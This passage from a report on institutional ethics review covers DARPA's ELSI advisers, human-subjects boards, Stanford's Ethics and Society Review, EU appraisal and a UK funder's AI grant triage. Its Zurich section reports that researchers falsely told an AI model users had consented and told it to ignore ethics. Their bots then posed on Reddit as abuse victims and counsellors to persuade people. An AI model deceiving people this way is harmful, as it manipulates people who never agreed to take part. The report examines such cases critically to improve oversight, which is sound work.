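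The committee wanted agencies to screen every proposed project, including classified ones. In its example process, applicants would list the ethical issues they saw in their own work, and an agency employee would then make an independent judgment. Projects that raised concerns would go to an internal committee, which could recommend changes, recommend against funding or refer the matter to higher authorities. The agency would also recheck projects while they ran, because early predictions about a technology are often wrong. No project would be allowed to run without the knowledge of the senior managers responsible for these issues.

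The committee also recommended making a particular senior official accountable. It pointed to engineering companies, where an engineer on a project reports to both the project manager and a head of engineering outside the project. If the team cuts corners, the company expects the engineer to tell the head of engineering. An ethics adviser with a similar second boss could take concerns to that person if the program manager did not want to listen. The committee left agencies free to choose another arrangement.

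DARPA officials told the Congressional Research Service by email in January 2018 that they had adopted a strategy informed by this report. They thought the strategy was effective, partly because of "positive feedback" from ELSI specialists (*Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, 2021). That is thin evidence, since specialists may welcome a strategy without knowing which projects it has changed. Some parts of the system did exist, including a requirement that managers of neuroscience programs engage an independent ELSI panel at the start of a project.

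Advisers also worked on Safe Genes, a program to control and reverse the effects of genome editing. Its researchers studied gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit them. According to Crootof (2024) in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, the program brought scientists and others together to draft a code of ethics for gene drive research. Such a code can influence a whole field, but drafting one is different from objecting to a particular experiment.

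DARPA's precautions did not prevent a public dispute over Insect Allies, a program to protect crops by using insects to carry viruses that alter plants. In October 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers wrote in Science that people might see it as an effort to develop biological weapons. DARPA replied that regulatory approval had been part of the program from the start. That reply addressed whether the technology could lawfully be released, but did not address how the research would look to a suspicious foreign government.

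### An adviser for every program

In 2024 DARPA appointed its first ELSI Visiting Scholar, Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond who studies accidents in war. Her job included developing a process to bring ELSI into the roughly 50 new programs the agency starts each year, according to DARPA's *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024). She thought DARPA was already asking many of the right questions informally. But DARPA was designing a standard step for every program ten years after the National Academies had recommended screening them all.

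Crootof described the process in a podcast interview, *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024). While a program is taking shape, its team meets Crootof or an outside expert. The adviser first makes sure they understand the problem and the proposed solutions. The group then discusses issues that could arise during the program itself, such as rules on animal research. Next, they assume the technology works and consider its effects, first in the near term and then over the long run. They ask who would benefit, who could be harmed, who would feel threatened, how somebody might turn the technology into a weapon and how others might respond. The adviser ends with recommendations, which might include talking to DARPA's lawyers, changing a target or setting up a working group of people the technology will affect.

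These questions are much better than Heilmeier's list at finding ethically explosive projects, because they cover people outside the program. Universal review also means that someone looks for problems even when managers haven't noticed any. If an adviser had asked who would feel threatened by FutureMAP, they might have thought of the king of Jordan.

The process has less force once somebody finds a problem. Crootof says the recommendations go to the program team, and the adviser has no veto. She saw herself as helping managers make better programs and did not want to be "the fun police", which is probably why managers talked to her so freely. Some wrote down points they had never considered. But a welcome adviser is under some pressure to present a concern as a suggested improvement, while opponents of an explosive project often want it to stop.

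DARPA also planned an advisory group to make sure that its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) program considered ELSI. ASIMOV aims to measure how well autonomous weapons and other military systems could follow human ethical norms. The agency hired seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, to build simulated scenarios for the tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems*. An advisory group can improve such tests, but people who think no machine should decide whom to kill would object to the weapons however well they scored. It is unclear whether the group has changed anything.

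Little is public about what happened to the wider effort in 2025 and 2026. DARPA's job notice, *Visiting Scholar Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications*, advertised a second one-year post starting in December 2024 or January 2025, and Crootof said in July 2024 that the agency was interviewing candidates. DARPA does not seem to have announced who got the job. In 2026 its website still carried a podcast episode introducing Crootof, with no mention of a successor. The process may have continued without publicity, since program managers and trained outside experts could run the conversations themselves. If it depended on the visiting scholar, it was even more vulnerable to staff turnover than the programs it covered.

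### Has a warning ever changed a project?

The best evidence on ELSI advice inside research teams comes from DARPA's Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) program. *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (DARPA, 2024) describes the program's aim as distinguishing hostile intent from harmless behavior in cities. Crootof belonged to URSA's ELSI working group before she became DARPA's visiting scholar. DARPA had planned to compare one track of the program that used the group's advice with another that did not. But the contractors thought every suggestion was good engineering and wanted to adopt them all, so DARPA dropped the comparison. The contractor that adopted the most advice was the only one to meet all its targets and move to the next phase.

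The advice made the system easier to understand, made its display less likely to bias the operator, and gave the operator more information and options. Crootof believes this reduced the risk of some accidents. It is less clear that the advice helped the contractor succeed, because a more capable contractor may have found it easier both to take suggestions and to hit its targets. DARPA abandoned the comparison that was meant to test this. Critics of URSA would probably object more to a machine judging which people on a city street look hostile than to the display.

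The contractors could make these changes without a decision from DARPA's leaders, so URSA shows little about escalation. In other DARPA examples, the program manager noticed the problem. The manager of a program on silent magnetic drives for submarines had planned research on how the magnetic fields might affect the environment before Crootof arrived.

None of these cases shows an ELSI adviser alerting a senior leader to a project that the leader then stopped. This may never have happened, but it would be hard to see from outside if it had. Crootof spent most of her first six months on programs that DARPA had not yet approved, and she was not allowed to talk about them.

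## Human-subjects review boards

DARPA's ethics advisers could not stop a program, but many university review boards can refuse permission for research on human subjects. These boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and ethics committees in most other countries, must examine such research before it starts. Congress made them compulsory for much federally funded research in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had spent 40 years studying hundreds of Black men with syphilis without treating them. Boards still look mainly for harm to participants and a lack of informed consent, the wrongs of Tuskegee. An AI project can horrify people for other reasons, and it may not have any participants in the legal sense.

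### How a board decides

Most American boards follow the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) applies to research that those agencies conduct or fund, and many universities hold their other research to similar standards.

The first step is to decide whether the regulations apply. The project must be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge, so a hospital that only wants to shorten its own waiting times usually falls outside. It must also involve human subjects, meaning living people whom the researchers interact with or whose private information they use in a form that could identify them. A team that downloads public posts or photographs from the web often does neither. In a 2021 study of papers that used Reddit data, cited in Retraction Watch's *Do you need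 informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, only 13.9% used a term such as "institutional review board", though some of the others may have had a review and not reported it.

Research on human subjects may still be exempt. Most surveys and interviews are exempt, as is observing people in public, if nobody could identify the participants from the records or if exposure would not hurt them. Brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults can also be exempt, but if researchers plan to deceive participants, the participants must first agree to be misled. The regulations do not specify who decides whether a study is exempt, and universities usually leave it to the board's staff.

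Everything else needs a review, which one experienced member can do if the risk is low. The board checks that the researchers have kept risks to participants as low as a sound design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Researchers must normally tell participants the study's purpose and risks and get their agreement to take part. A board can waive consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life or routine tests, the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must explain the study to participants afterwards.

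The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Researchers need its approval before they change an approved study, unless the change removes an immediate danger. The board can also suspend work that breaks its conditions. A university's leaders can block a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has rejected.

### Harms a board may not weigh

A review board can refuse to approve a study, but its remit is narrow. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board evaluating risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

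Suppose a laboratory pays 40 volunteers to walk on a treadmill so that it can train software to recognize people by their gait, and a police force wants the software to identify masked protesters. The board would ask whether the volunteers might trip, who will see the videos, and whether the volunteers know what the research is for. It should not consider how the software later affects the protesters, because they are not subjects of the study and those effects come from applying the knowledge gained. Yet the board does count the importance of that knowledge in the study's favor, so its assessment is one-sided. A member alarmed by the police force's plans could still call the university's president, but the regulations don't require it.

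There are good reasons for the limit. Without it, a board could block a study of whether immigration lowers wages because its members feared what politicians would do with the answer. Universities choose board members to protect participants, and they have no special ability to predict how society will use a discovery.

Much of what makes AI research ethically explosive is outside the scope of human-subjects review. A board could have correctly approved every one of Hanson's laboratory trials with students without discussing whether the Pentagon should run a prediction market that covered deaths in the Middle East.

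### The Zurich experiment

The University of Zurich case was different because the researchers secretly experimented on people, which is the kind of research review boards exist to examine. An ethics committee reviewed the plan and saw much of what was wrong with it, but the experiment went ahead anyway.

Under Swiss law, studies of diseases or of the structure and function of the body need an application to a cantonal ethics committee. Most other work by the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences goes to the faculty's own committee. The university's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), explains the division. For example, a psychologist who collects saliva needs to apply to the cantonal committee, but one who records only behavior usually does not.

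The University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020) describes the faculty committee's procedure. The committee examines a project when the project's leader applies, then sends the leader a positive, conditionally positive, or negative opinion. Members have a duty of secrecy, and the committee reports to the faculty on its work once a year.

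In April 2024, a researcher at the university submitted a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate. One of its four studies would put AI chatbots into online forums. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging", a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university stressed that this advice was not legally binding. The researchers said the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. It is unclear whether the committee made its advice a formal condition.

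From November 2024 to March 2025, the team ran its bots on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to the writer of a reply they find persuasive, so the researchers could use deltas to measure success. They tested three kinds of AI commenter: a generic one, one trained on the forum's style, and a personalized one. For the personalized version, a second AI model read the poster's Reddit history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had consented, and instructed it "do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

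The team began with 34 accounts. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks, according to Ho (2025), *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, and the other 13 kept posting. They posted 1,783 comments over about four months. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the bots also invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one bot that claimed to be a victim of statutory rape at 15, one that argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man" and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said they had checked every comment to make sure none was harmful, but one argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study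 after backlash*.

The 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, a rate of less than 8%. The researchers' draft paper reported success rates of 18% for the personalized version and 17% for the generic one, against about 3% for human commenters, so the two AI rates must come from a smaller set of comments. A more serious problem is that the team's instructions forbade lying about facts but told the model "you are allowed to make up a persona". In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that anyone free to invent personal stories, human or machine, might out-argue people who stick to the truth. This doubt about the results also matters for the ethics, because the researchers defended the experiment by the importance of what they would learn.

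### Warning, complaint and outcry

The public found out because the researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators after collecting the data. The moderators complained to the university and were told that the committee had formally warned the principal investigator, but that suppressing the project would be disproportionate because it "yields important insights" and its risks were minimal. The committee also said it had no authority to block publication, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

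On April 26, 2025, the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", said the company had not known about it, and announced formal legal demands. By April 29 the researchers had decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that they later apologized and promised to stop using the data. The outcome of Reddit's demands is unclear.

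The committee had therefore identified two of the main objections, the uninformed participants and the broken rules, a year before anybody outside raised them. But it sent its opinion back to the project's leader, the one person with a reason to play it down. Because the committee had a duty of secrecy and reported only once a year, a dean or rector was unlikely to hear about one worrying study in time, and nobody has shown that any did. As in the health institute example, this looks like a concern that somebody saw but did not report to superiors, although here even the people who saw it had no power to refuse the study.

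A better committee might not have foreseen the invented identities. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said she would have checked whether the risk was low, whether another method could answer the question, whether the knowledge justified going without consent, and whether the researchers would tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers need a school's permission to work with its pupils. She thought that the AI posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted that she might not have predicted it.

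The moderators also accused the team of changing its method after the review. They said the committee had considered arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers then switched to personalized ones without going back, according to Search Engine Journal. The committee's rules may not have clearly required them to go back. Under those rules, a project leader should apply again when a change means that a "no" on the faculty's ethics checklist is no longer clearly a "no". A study that secretly tests people's reactions to bots would already have answered "yes" to the questions about unwitting participants and deception, and making the deception more intrusive would not change those answers. On a literal reading, the riskiest studies therefore had the most freedom to change. The *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022), which appears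 to be Zurich's version from that period, asks whether researchers will have participants reveal sensitive information, but not whether software will infer it.

It was also unclear who was responsible for the study. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said the researchers were responsible, rather than the university, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterward. That account is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the warning went to somebody else or to a person the university no longer employed. Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

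After the complaint, the committee still thought the risks were minimal. That may be defensible if risk means lasting injury to the people who argued with the bots, but Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Much of the anger was about the deception itself. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had joined the forum because it felt like a safe place for people to talk, told Ho that the experiment left him feeling violated. This fits the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, in which dishonesty weighed more heavily than risk in people's judgments of AI.

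### What Zurich changed

The University of Zurich promised to investigate and to review how it assesses studies, and the committee said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. The university does not appear to have published the investigation's findings. It has changed its self-assessment checklist for researchers without a stated reason. The *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) includes a question, absent from the 2022 version, on whether a study might conflict with the norms of a community or platform whose members take part (question 10). An explanatory note recommends working with the community's representatives. Researchers may depart from local rules if they weigh and justify doing so.

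Question 10 would have drawn attention to r/changemyview's ban on bots, but the committee had already noticed that problem in 2024 without a checklist. The other rules have not become stricter. In the 2022 version, researchers who answered "yes" to any of the main questions had to apply to the committee, while the 2026 version only recommends applying. Under the 2025 guide, researchers still decide whether a change to a group of studies needs a new application, and the committee has no power to stop a study.

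The guide requires researchers who deceive participants to tell them immediately after collecting the data. Researchers who gather data covertly must then get written consent to use it. If Zurich had enforced these rules for the Reddit experiment, the team would have had to contact the people its bots had answered and ask each for permission.

### Facebook, Duke and Cambridge

A binding veto would have helped at Zurich, but American boards have a veto and have missed explosive projects too. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from some users and negative posts from others. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote. The effect was tiny, but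 people around the world were outraged that a company had tried to alter users' moods without telling them.

Cornell University, where Hancock worked, said its board had not reviewed the experiment because Facebook had run it and Hancock had seen only the results, not data on individual users. The board therefore concluded that Hancock was not engaged in research on human subjects. This is a reasonable reading of a rule about researchers' roles, but it meant that a board with the power to refuse never considered the feature that later caused the outcry. Facebook, a private company using its own money, had no legal duty to ask a board. It later admitted that it had handled the study wrongly. The Zurich researcher's departure left a similar gap, because a university board generally has authority only over the university's own people.

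To help software follow a person from one camera to the next, a Duke University team led by the computer scientist Carlo Tomasi filmed more than 2,000 people walking across the campus in 2014. A university board had reviewed the project and set conditions. The team put the footage online in 2016, and researchers around the world used it, including some at Chinese companies that make surveillance equipment. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey traced where it had gone, and the Financial Times reported on his work in April 2019. Duke then found that the team had departed from the approved plan by filming outdoors instead of indoors and giving anyone access to the data. The team withdrew the dataset and Tomasi apologized to the people in it, but copies were already circulating.

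Duke's board approved a plan that might never have caused a scandal. The board had done its main job, but for three years it relied on the researchers to report any changes, and they did not. Checking the project's public download page would have revealed the breach.

The University of Cambridge's board objected most firmly. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist there, had set up a private company that used a personality quiz to collect Facebook data from about a quarter of a million people and tens of millions of their friends. The company did this for a political consultancy linked to Cambridge Analytica. In 2015 Kogan asked a university ethics panel to let him use the data for academic research as well. The panel refused because the friends had never agreed to take part, and it told him that Facebook's approach to consent fell far below what the university expected. Kogan appealed, arguing that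 other researchers used such data.

The refusal kept the data out of one university study, but Kogan's company had already finished collecting it outside the panel's control. The public learned of the affair in March 2018, when a former Cambridge Analytica employee went to the press, and journalists obtained the panel's correspondence the following month. It is unclear whether anyone told the university's leaders in 2015 that a member of staff held private details of tens of millions of people. The panel had been asked only whether Kogan could use the data, and it answered that question well. A rule requiring panels to report serious refusals to senior management might have given the university three years' warning.

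### Should boards have a wider remit?

Solid evidence on how well boards handle AI research is scarce. There seems to be no public count of the AI studies that boards have refused or changed, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of the Zurich experiment and the reactions to it. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network of academics and others who study technology companies, called the experiment plainly unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (AI Incident Database, 2025). It urged boards to be extra vigilant about generative AI and offered them advice from specialists. Such advice might have helped the Zurich committee, which had to anticipate what a chatbot would make up.

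The simplest reform is to make researchers ask a community's representatives for permission first, as Hurst would have done. The Zurich team argued that people behave differently when they know somebody is trying to persuade them, and the moderators confirmed that they would have refused. But researchers can get moderators' permission without warning every user, and this forum's moderators had worked with researchers before. OpenAI had instead tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's debates. This method cannot show how people react in a live argument, but it may be good enough for many purposes.

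Requiring permission from the company that owns a platform is harder to defend, because companies could then veto research into their own conduct. The Coalition notes that they already cite ethics scandals when they restrict outside researchers. Moderators have a better claim to be asked, since they look after the people in the study and do not profit from them.

The Coalition also thinks companies are probably running many more such experiments, with less oversight than academics have. It wants regulators to support transparency about experiments on the public. Sending every company test to a board would be unworkable, because large websites constantly test small changes on their users. A duty to disclose would be much less burdensome, but people would often learn of an experiment only after they had been part of it.

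The boldest proposal is to let boards weigh harm to people outside the study, which would mean removing the American limit on considering long-range effects. Zurich has moved slightly in this direction. Its notes to question 10 warn that research can harm a group or society as a whole even when it respects each participant's rights. A board can consult representatives of a group close to the study, such as the members of one forum. But it has nobody to consult on behalf of society at large, and its members could easily rely on their politics instead of evidence. Considering these wider harms would also add work for committees that already leave much of the checking to researchers.

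Extending review boards' remit to cover harm to society would not have prevented the scandals at Zurich, Facebook or Duke. The people wronged were the studies' own subjects, whom boards were already supposed to protect. Those cases call for binding decisions, authority over researchers wherever they work, and checks after approval. A wider remit matters for projects like the gait software, which puts protesters at risk but not the volunteers. For such projects, some universities have kept their boards' remit unchanged and have a separate panel review harm to society, with the power to hold up a researcher's grant.

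## Ethics review as a condition of funding

Stanford University set up a panel of this kind, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), in 2020 because its human-subjects board did not review most AI research. In many other countries, an existing board could have done this review. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) surveyed 22 countries and found that only the United States forbids boards from considering a study's effects on society.

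The panel's founders didn't want to rely on researchers volunteering for review. They tied it to grant applications because researchers applying for grants wanted something from the university. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives grants to the university's own researchers, agreed to hold back the money until the review was over.

### How the review works

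Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a process with five steps:

1. Applicants attach a statement of about a page to their grant proposal. They describe the project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anybody in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
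2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants never see the scores, which the panel's chairs use to decide which proposals the whole panel should discuss.
4. The panel clears some projects and asks the other teams to respond to its comments. The first comments are anonymous, to protect relations between colleagues. After that a chair handles the exchange, by email or in a meeting.
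5. When the panel is satisfied, it recommends the project and HAI releases the money.

The second half of the statement requires applicants to explain what they will do about the risks they name, because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

In one case, six professors wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. It also worried that software rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term might learn to concentrate on the students most likely to stay and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher in the room and to working with experts on educational equity, and the panel approved the project.

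Stanford HAI's ethics review panel can delay a grant but can only recommend refusing one, because HAI kept the final decision. Margaret Levi, a political scientist who helped found the review, said that "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher", according to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021).

### The first 41 proposals

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six teams seeking large grants and ten of those seeking small ones to respond. In the end it supported all 41, although at least one panelist had been interested in vetoing several.

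Bernstein and colleagues, who had designed the review, then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects and got replies from 23 projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the process had influenced their research design. All of them were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whose projects the panel had cleared at once would do so only if they had to. And 73% agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely.

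The last figure is the most relevant to avoiding scandals, but it measures what researchers believed. Nobody had asked for their views before the review, and a few had applied to this program because it included one. In interviews covering 15 of the projects, only four people could name a concrete change they had made. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panelists raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what researchers remember or how grateful they feel.

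Some of the changes were substantive. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, was planning buildings that sense how their occupants are feeling and adapt to them. The panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor their staff, a risk her team had not thought through. The team expanded its research on privacy and began looking at new ways to anonymize the data.

Other remedies were weak. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work recognized that oppressive employers and governments might use them for surveillance. After some discussion, the researchers promised to explain the device's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper they published. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk. But an employer who wants to spy on workers can ignore the papers, and the promise would not satisfy anyone who thinks such sensors should not exist.

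### Warnings on nearly every project

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, worth over $67 million, Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation. The staff record which risks come up in each project:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening existing inequalities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
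| Errors and malfunctions | 34% |
| Leaving out the communities affected | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

These shares add up to 329%, so the average project raised more than three of the seven risks. Suppose that four of 160 projects were ethically explosive and that the panel warned of possible misuse in all four. If 61% of projects received that warning, about 98 would have it, and the warning alone would not distinguish the four from the rest.

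Most of the warnings are meant to improve ordinary projects. Researchers building a tool to diagnose cancer, for example, should check it for racial bias even if no newspaper would write about it. The scores from 1 to 5, however, might single out the few explosive projects. Based on the first year's experience, Bernstein and colleagues thought that different panelists would give the same proposal similar scores. It is unclear how well those scores match the reactions of people outside the university, and Stanford does not appear to have compared them with what happened to the projects later.

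The kinds of risk that the panelists look for may matter more. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the first year's comments into 14 themes, and none of them was deception, which weighed heavily in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues. Suppose the health institute's pill-reminder project had come to Stanford. Panelists could have pointed out that the system might misunderstand some accents, that the voicemail messages were private and that criminals could clone voices too. The laboratory could have fixed all of these problems, and the system would still have called a widow every morning in her dead husband's voice. A medical anthropologist on the panel might well have objected to this, but the statement form would not have prompted that objection. The organizers could add a question about whether outsiders would think that nobody should do the project.

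The panel also sees only projects that apply to the funders it works with. Bernstein and colleagues say this protects academic freedom, since researchers can still take a project to another funder. For the same reason, a refusal might not stop an explosive project, much as the Cambridge panel's refusal did not undo what Kogan's company had already done.

### Applicants who saw the misuse themselves

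One group of applicants wanted to build software to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. While working through the examples of risks in the statement form, they realized somebody could use the tool to identify and develop toxic chemicals. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panelists pressed them to go further, because the tool would attract malicious users.

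The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel voluntarily, and its staff began to develop a framework for limiting the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The applicants identified the problem in a page of writing before the grant began, but only because they were willing to look for it. Others might have preferred not to think about it, leaving the panelists to notice it themselves. Even with willing applicants, the first remedies were weak, because a notice about proper uses will not deter someone looking for a poison.

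It is also unclear what happened to the project, or whether anybody told the university's senior leaders about it. HAI had to receive the panel's recommendation before releasing the money, but the panel had no stated duty to tell anyone more senior. Federal officials may have heard about the concern before Stanford's president did.

### Ethics appraisal in the European Union

The European Union applies a similar condition to far more research. Under Horizon 2020, its 2014–2020 research program, applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues such as work with human participants, personal data or possible military use. After the scientific evaluation, proposals in line for funding went through an ethics review. At least two outside experts screened each proposal, and those with serious or complex issues got a fuller assessment. The experts could clear a proposal, clear it with conditions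 or, very rarely, reject it.

*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) analyzed this process for two large parts of the program, which funded research fellowships, doctoral training networks and ambitious individual projects. Of 8,482 proposals in line for funding between 2016 and 2019, the experts attached conditions to 4,936, or 58%. In those proposals the applicants had declared about 8,000 issues and the experts found about 18,300. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering (including information science), where the experts found more than three times as many issues as the applicants had declared.

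These ratios exaggerate how much applicants miss, because the study left out the proposals the experts cleared without conditions, where applicants had presumably done better. The experts may also have listed trivial issues, since finding issues was their job. Still, the result is consistent with Stanford's, where panelists usually found something the applicants had left out. A funder that relied on applicants to declare the problems in their own proposals would miss many of them.

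The EU's conditions had less force than Stanford's because the EU did not always withhold money until they were met. For the fellowships and training networks, more than 99% of the conditions were due after the parties had signed the grant agreement, typically in the third month for fellowships and the twelfth for training networks. For the individual projects, the figure was 26%. Once a team has hired people and started work, a funder is much less likely to stop the project.

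### A lie detector for travelers

The EU's best-known failure came from a different part of the same program. The EU spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project to develop a prototype lie detector for people who want to enter the EU. Travelers would answer questions at home in front of a webcam, and AI software would judge from their faces and behavior whether they were telling the truth. Independent scientists doubt that anybody can detect lies from fleeting facial expressions. The only published scientific assessments of the technology came from Manchester Metropolitan University, a project member whose scientists had patented it and were selling it through a company.

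Much of what the public knows about the project comes from Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party who sued to get its documents. He opposes the technology, which may color his account. According to his *iBorderCtrl*, the European Commission defended the project by citing an independent ethics evaluation but refused to release it. Answering Breyer's parliamentary questions, the commissioner for home affairs admitted that the project had not calculated what share of people the software labeled as possible liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups.

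The Commission's other defense was that iBorderCtrl was only research, with no plan to put a working system into use. DARPA responded to privacy concerns about Total Information Awareness in much the same way. But according to iBorderCtrl's communications plan, parts of which the Commission had blacked out, the partners recognized that border guards could not use the technology without a new law. They planned to approach members of parliament and border authorities to encourage one. An ethics review that considers only the research will miss a plan like this.

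Breyer sued in March 2019. In December 2021 the EU's General Court gave him access to passages on the ethics, legality and reliability of such technology in general, but let the authorities withhold passages about iBorderCtrl itself to protect the partners' commercial interests. He lost his appeal in September 2023.

Secrecy makes it hard to say which of the four outcomes this was. The withheld passages cover human dignity, discrimination and the danger of stigmatizing people, so somebody inside the project had evidently seen the main objections. It is unclear whether those objections went any further, or whether senior officials read them and thought the research was worth doing anyway. Keeping ethics reports confidential may let experts write more frankly and make companies more willing to take part. But the Commission wanted the public to trust the project because of an evaluation that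 nobody outside could read. Publishing the experts' main concerns and conditions, without the technical details, would have given critics something to check.

### Who reviews the funder?

Grant conditions apply to applicants, but sometimes the objectionable idea comes from the funder. After funding one lie detector, the EU paid for a follow-up project, TRESSPASS, which again tested ways of judging travelers' sincerity, so its officials seem to have wanted this kind of technology. Breyer has proposed that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency should study how a research objective would affect people's rights before the EU invites bids.

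A UK funder's own methods caused an outcry in 2026. In June, CRANE (2026), a cybersecurity research network supported by the country's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), invited bids for about £580,000 in small grants. Applicants had to identify any ethical issues and dual-use risks in their projects and explain how they would manage them. Suggested topics included ways to keep people in meaningful control when they work with AI.

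CRANE also warned applicants that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, but promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a human panel would make the final ranking decisions. On September 25, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any human read them, which dismayed academics. By October 5, CRANE had committed to redoing the whole review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

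CRANE had some excuse. UKRI has said that some of its calls attract very high numbers of applications, and *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) notes that people partly blame AI for making it easier to apply. CRANE let applicants use AI to write their proposals, so using it to read them may not have seemed odd. The warning was literally true, since people did rank the proposals the software let through. But few applicants would have taken it to mean that software alone could reject them. As with the public notice about FutureMAP, CRANE had disclosed the plan in words that didn't alarm anyone.

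UKRI got much of the criticism, though it is unclear whether anyone there knew how CRANE meant to use the software. The sums were small and the decision was administrative, so understandably nobody would have thought to brief a chief executive. If CRANE's leaders had filled in the ethics section of their own application form, they would have had to explain what would happen if the software rejected a good proposal. They might then have had someone read the rejected half of the proposals, or at least a sample.

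It would be better still if somebody else read the answers, because CRANE drew its award panel from its own leadership and advisory board. Funders already pay outside experts to look for ethical problems in applications, and they could send the same experts their own calls for proposals and AI tools. That would be cheap and much quicker than asking a rights agency to study every call. But the experts would be criticizing the people who pay them, which is the problem Lori Andrews ran into at the genome project.

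## Dual-use research committees

The question about dual-use risks on CRANE's application form comes from the life sciences, where governments have long feared that research could help someone start an epidemic. Committees there look only for dual-use research, not for ethically explosive projects in general, so the health institute's cloned voices would not have interested them. But few projects alarm the public more than making a virus more dangerous, and these committees have unusually detailed rules about who must report what to whom.

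### Lists, committees and funders

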